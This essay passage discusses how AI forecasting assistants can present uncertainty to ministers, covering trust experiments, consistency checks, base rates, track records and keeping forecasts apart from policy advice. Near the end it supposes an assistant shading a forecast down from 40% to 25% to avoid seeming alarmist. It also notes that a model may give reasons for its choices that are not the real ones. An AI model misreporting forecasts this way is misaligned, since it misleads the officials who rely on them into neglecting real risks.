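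However, a 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University says that agencies defined these confidence ratings differently and that senior readers struggled to understand them. Confidence also overlaps with probability. The paper gives the example of analysts who say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but have low confidence in this judgment. That makes no sense, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty. In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, but later dropped the trial.

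An AI forecaster could instead state how far particular news would move its forecast. Suppose the chance of conflict is 60%, and peace talks planned for 10 March are as likely to collapse as to go ahead. The forecast would fall to 45% if they go ahead and rise to 75% if they collapse. These numbers are consistent, because

0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 75% = 60%

If the forecaster expected the news to raise the forecast on average, the forecast should already be higher.

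This also helps the minister decide whether to wait, which a confidence rating of "moderate" would not do. If the ministry would send troops at 75% but not at 45%, waiting until 10 March may be worthwhile. If it would send them in either case, it has no reason to wait for the talks.

US standards and the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* already ask analysts to name, where appropriate, developments that would change their uncertainty. Estimating how much each development would change the forecast is only a proposal, and models may not do it well. In the strategy game described earlier, they usually adjusted their forecasts in the right direction in response to a new fact, but by much too much.

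### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Advisers sometimes hide their doubts for fear that people will stop listening. Experiments suggest that specific statements of uncertainty reduce trust only a little, while vague ones can reduce it more. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

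| Uncertainty shown | Average trust in the number |
|---|---|
| None | 4.52 |
| Range | 4.31 |
| Vague sentence | 3.51 |

Only the drop for the vague sentence was statistically significant. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* also found that expressing uncertainty without numbers lowered trust in the information more than giving a range did. Both studies were about present facts, so they do not directly show how people react to uncertain forecasts.

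Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested reactions to forecasts in 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind advice given as a range or a probability. However, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people tended to follow a forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

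A range could make a forecast more persuasive even if the range is wrong. For example, the models' ranges for measles cases were far too low, and showing them might have made a health ministry more willing to rely on the forecast. A developer should therefore compare a system's ranges with past outcomes before showing them to anyone.

Trust is also the wrong goal if it rises or falls equally for good and bad forecasts. Research on AI advice is less encouraging on this point. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding that hedged answers made people less likely to accept an AI system's advice, without making people's own answers more accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual word fragments made people agree with the AI more, while marking it on the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. Marking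 it on relations within the answer led people to follow fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because the display made the answer seem already checked.

The closest evidence on officials comes from Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*. They interviewed people across UK intelligence and government, then ran an exercise in which senior officials had to respond to intelligence partly derived from AI. The officials scrutinised it more than they would other intelligence and wanted confirmation from other sources. Those with technical knowledge dominated the discussion, and one participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Officials are probably more used to AI now, but a technical account of uncertainty could still exclude the person who has to decide.

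### Checks before the reader sees a forecast

A minister who sees one probability cannot tell whether it contradicts the system's other forecasts. Software can check this beforehand by asking for both the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't. If the system gives conflict a 60% chance and no conflict a 52% chance, the total is 112%, and rescaling to 100% would lower the chance of conflict to 60/112, or 54%. The contradiction also suggests that the forecast may be less reliable, because models with more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate. The check doubles the computation for each forecast, and it cannot detect a model that is systematically too optimistic.

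Related forecasts should also fit together. Conflict by June cannot be more likely than conflict by December. Suppose the system puts the overall chance of conflict at 35%, but says 70% if the talks fail and 30% if they continue, with a 40% chance of failure. The last three numbers imply

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

At least one of the four forecasts must be wrong, but the check cannot show which. Xu and colleagues also list sensitivity to small changes in the input as a weakness of AI forecasters, so the software could submit the question in several wordings and warn the reader if the answers differ widely.

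The briefing should show the base rate beside the forecast. If 14 of 40 similar standoffs led to fighting within six months, the base rate is 35%, and an official who sees a forecast of 60% can ask what justifies the extra 25 points. Deciding which standoffs count as similar is the hard part. Including only those where both sides moved artillery might raise the base rate to 50% but leave just eight cases. It is also unclear how much base rates improve AI forecasts, because the experiment described earlier added them and changed its article filter at the same time.

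A long list of sources can make a forecast look better supported than it is. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's AI system whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. That count does not show how many of the sources were independent, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. The number of original reports behind a forecast would be more useful, but software often can't tell which articles share a source. A second AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, since all three may have relied on much the same published research.

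The system's record on similar questions may influence readers more than its stated confidence does. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study in which people's acceptance of AI advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. But records on narrow topics are short. If eight of 12 similar events happened, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 90%. Including less similar questions would narrow that range but make the record less relevant.

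A thin track record can also give decision makers an excuse to dismiss forecasts they dislike. In the Astral Codex Ten post, the writer asked two systems for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause the writer supports, and got 1% and 2.2%. The writer decided that the systems were probably not good at such questions, but admitted that this looked bad in an article urging others to trust them. A ministry could guard against this by deciding, before it sees any forecasts, which kinds of question it will use a system for.

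### Asking the official first

Whether an official sees the AI forecast before making their own estimate affects how much a ministry learns from each. Suppose an official would put the chance of conflict at 30% unaided, and the AI forecast is 60%. If the official writes down 30% first, the ministry can average the two and get 45%. If the official sees the AI forecast first and says 50%, the average is 55%. That average counts the AI forecast twice, once directly and once through its influence on the official's estimate.

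Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept a machine's advice, for example by asking them for their own estimate first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that these designs may reduce over-reliance but take more effort. Making a first estimate could also lead officials to cling to a poor guess, and someone who knows nothing about a country gains little by inventing a number. A ministry might therefore require a first estimate only for important decisions, and only from people who know the subject.

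The same order can protect the agenda if, as suggested earlier, the ministry writes its own list before asking the assistant what is missing. The assistant should then label whatever it adds. If it must shorten a list, it should state the selection rule, such as "the five risks with the greatest expected damage, out of 23 considered", and name the items that narrowly missed inclusion. Software should apply the rule, because the reasons a model gives for its selection may not be the real ones.

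An assistant can describe where it looked for risks, for example by saying that it searched only English-language news since 2020. An official then knows where to look next for risks that the assistant did not think of and so could not list.

The wording of a question influences the answer, so the assistant can also suggest other framings. If the ministry asks how to secure the border, the assistant could suggest asking how to protect people who live near it or how to keep the talks going. US analysts must already assess plausible alternatives to their main judgment. But extra framings give officials more to read, and the assistant still chooses which ones to offer. These ways of protecting the agenda are all proposals, and nobody appears to have tested whether they change what officials consider.

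### Separating the forecast from the advice

"Prioritise border security" depends on value judgments as well as a forecast. Suppose reinforcing the border would cost $30 million and prevent $100 million of damage if conflict broke out. Counting only money, it is worth doing if

probability × $100 million > $30 million

which means any probability above 30%. A forecast of 60% is well above that. But new checkpoints would also cut farmers off from their land. If the minister considers that harm as bad as losing another $40 million, the threshold rises to 70%, and the same forecast now counts against the plan. An assistant that tells the minister to prioritise border security has already decided how much the farmers matter.

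Under the US standards, a preference for a particular policy must not influence analysts' judgments. Astral Codex Ten proposes something similar for AI. An assistant asked how to vote would describe what the country might look like under each candidate, then discuss with the user which future is better.

This needs forecasts of what each choice would cause, which are harder to make and check than ordinary forecasts. The assistant could also steer the user by choosing which outcomes to forecast, for example economic growth under each candidate but not civil liberties. Some officials will want a recommendation. The assistant can give one separately when asked, and state the values behind it: "If you count the farmers' losses at less than $30 million, reinforcing the border is worthwhile."

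### The briefing line, rewritten

Here is an invented version of the minister's briefing that follows these rules:

> Fighting that kills at least 25 people is likely (60%) by 30 June if current policy continues. The forecast would fall to about 45% if the talks on 10 March go ahead, and rise to about 75% if they collapse. Of 40 similar standoffs, 14 (35%) led to such fighting within six months. This forecast is higher because both armies have moved artillery to the border, according to two independent reports. Of 50 similar conflicts to which this system gave a 50–70% chance, 27 happened. You estimated 40% before seeing this forecast. You listed two options, reinforcing the border and preparing shelters for refugees. The assistant added a third, offering to host the talks, and left out options that could not take effect by June. The options differ in how well they serve three goals: securing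 the border, protecting nearby residents and preserving the talks.

The briefing makes no recommendation. It also gives no forecasts for the individual options, because the evidence that models can forecast the effects of such policies is still weak. Some of the features it includes are much better supported than others.

| Feature | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Number beside the word | Tested; improves understanding |
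| Specific uncertainty instead of vague doubt | Tested; costs little trust |
| Official's estimate first | Related designs tested; may reduce over-reliance |
| Record on similar questions | Partly tested; seeing accuracy affects acceptance |
| Base rate | Tested for accuracy, but only alongside other changes |
| Effect of future news on the forecast | Proposed; official standards ask for indicators without numbers |
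| Number of independent reports | Proposed |
| Labelled additions, omissions and rival goals | Proposed |
| No recommendation | Official rules limit policy advocacy; effect on choices untested |

The tests of these features mostly used members of the public, and none tried a complete briefing like this one on ministers.

### Busy readers and blanket hedging

One objection is that a minister will read the first line and skip the rest. Wintle and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a study of climate reports, in which participants opened a link to the table of probabilities only about one time in eight. In their own pilot, only four of 12 people noticed a pop-up note.

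Hughes and colleagues recommend putting a plain assessment first and making technical details available on request. That works for details an analyst can check for the minister, such as the system's record. But if few people open the technical details, anything that could change the decision has to go in the plain assessment. The rewritten briefing therefore starts with the event, the probability, the deadline and the date on which the forecast is most likely to change, which is more useful than "conflict is likely" even to a minister who reads no further.

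Another objection is that presenting so much uncertainty will encourage ministers to do nothing. Suppose a ministry acts when a risk exceeds 30%, and an assistant lowers its forecast from 40% to 25% to avoid seeming alarmist. The ministry then does nothing about a risk it would otherwise have acted on. Under the US standards, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and a developer could hold an assistant to the same rule.

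Attaching "AI can make mistakes" to every forecast has a similar problem, because it doesn't help readers decide which forecasts to doubt. Kent worried that analysts who called too many trivial things "possible" would make readers less alert to the possibilities that mattered. General warnings also do little to correct a bias, as *OptimismBench* found by warning a model about its optimism. A developer who knows that a system's forecasts of conflict are 10 points too high should lower them before anyone sees them.

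A caveat is worth including if it could change the minister's decision. If the ministry acts when a forecast reaches 50%, one such caveat is "Both reports of artillery may come from the same source, and if they do, the forecast is 45%." The briefing should also treat doing nothing as an option, with its own drawbacks and its own forecast. Otherwise, an unsure minister may choose it without comparing it with the other options.
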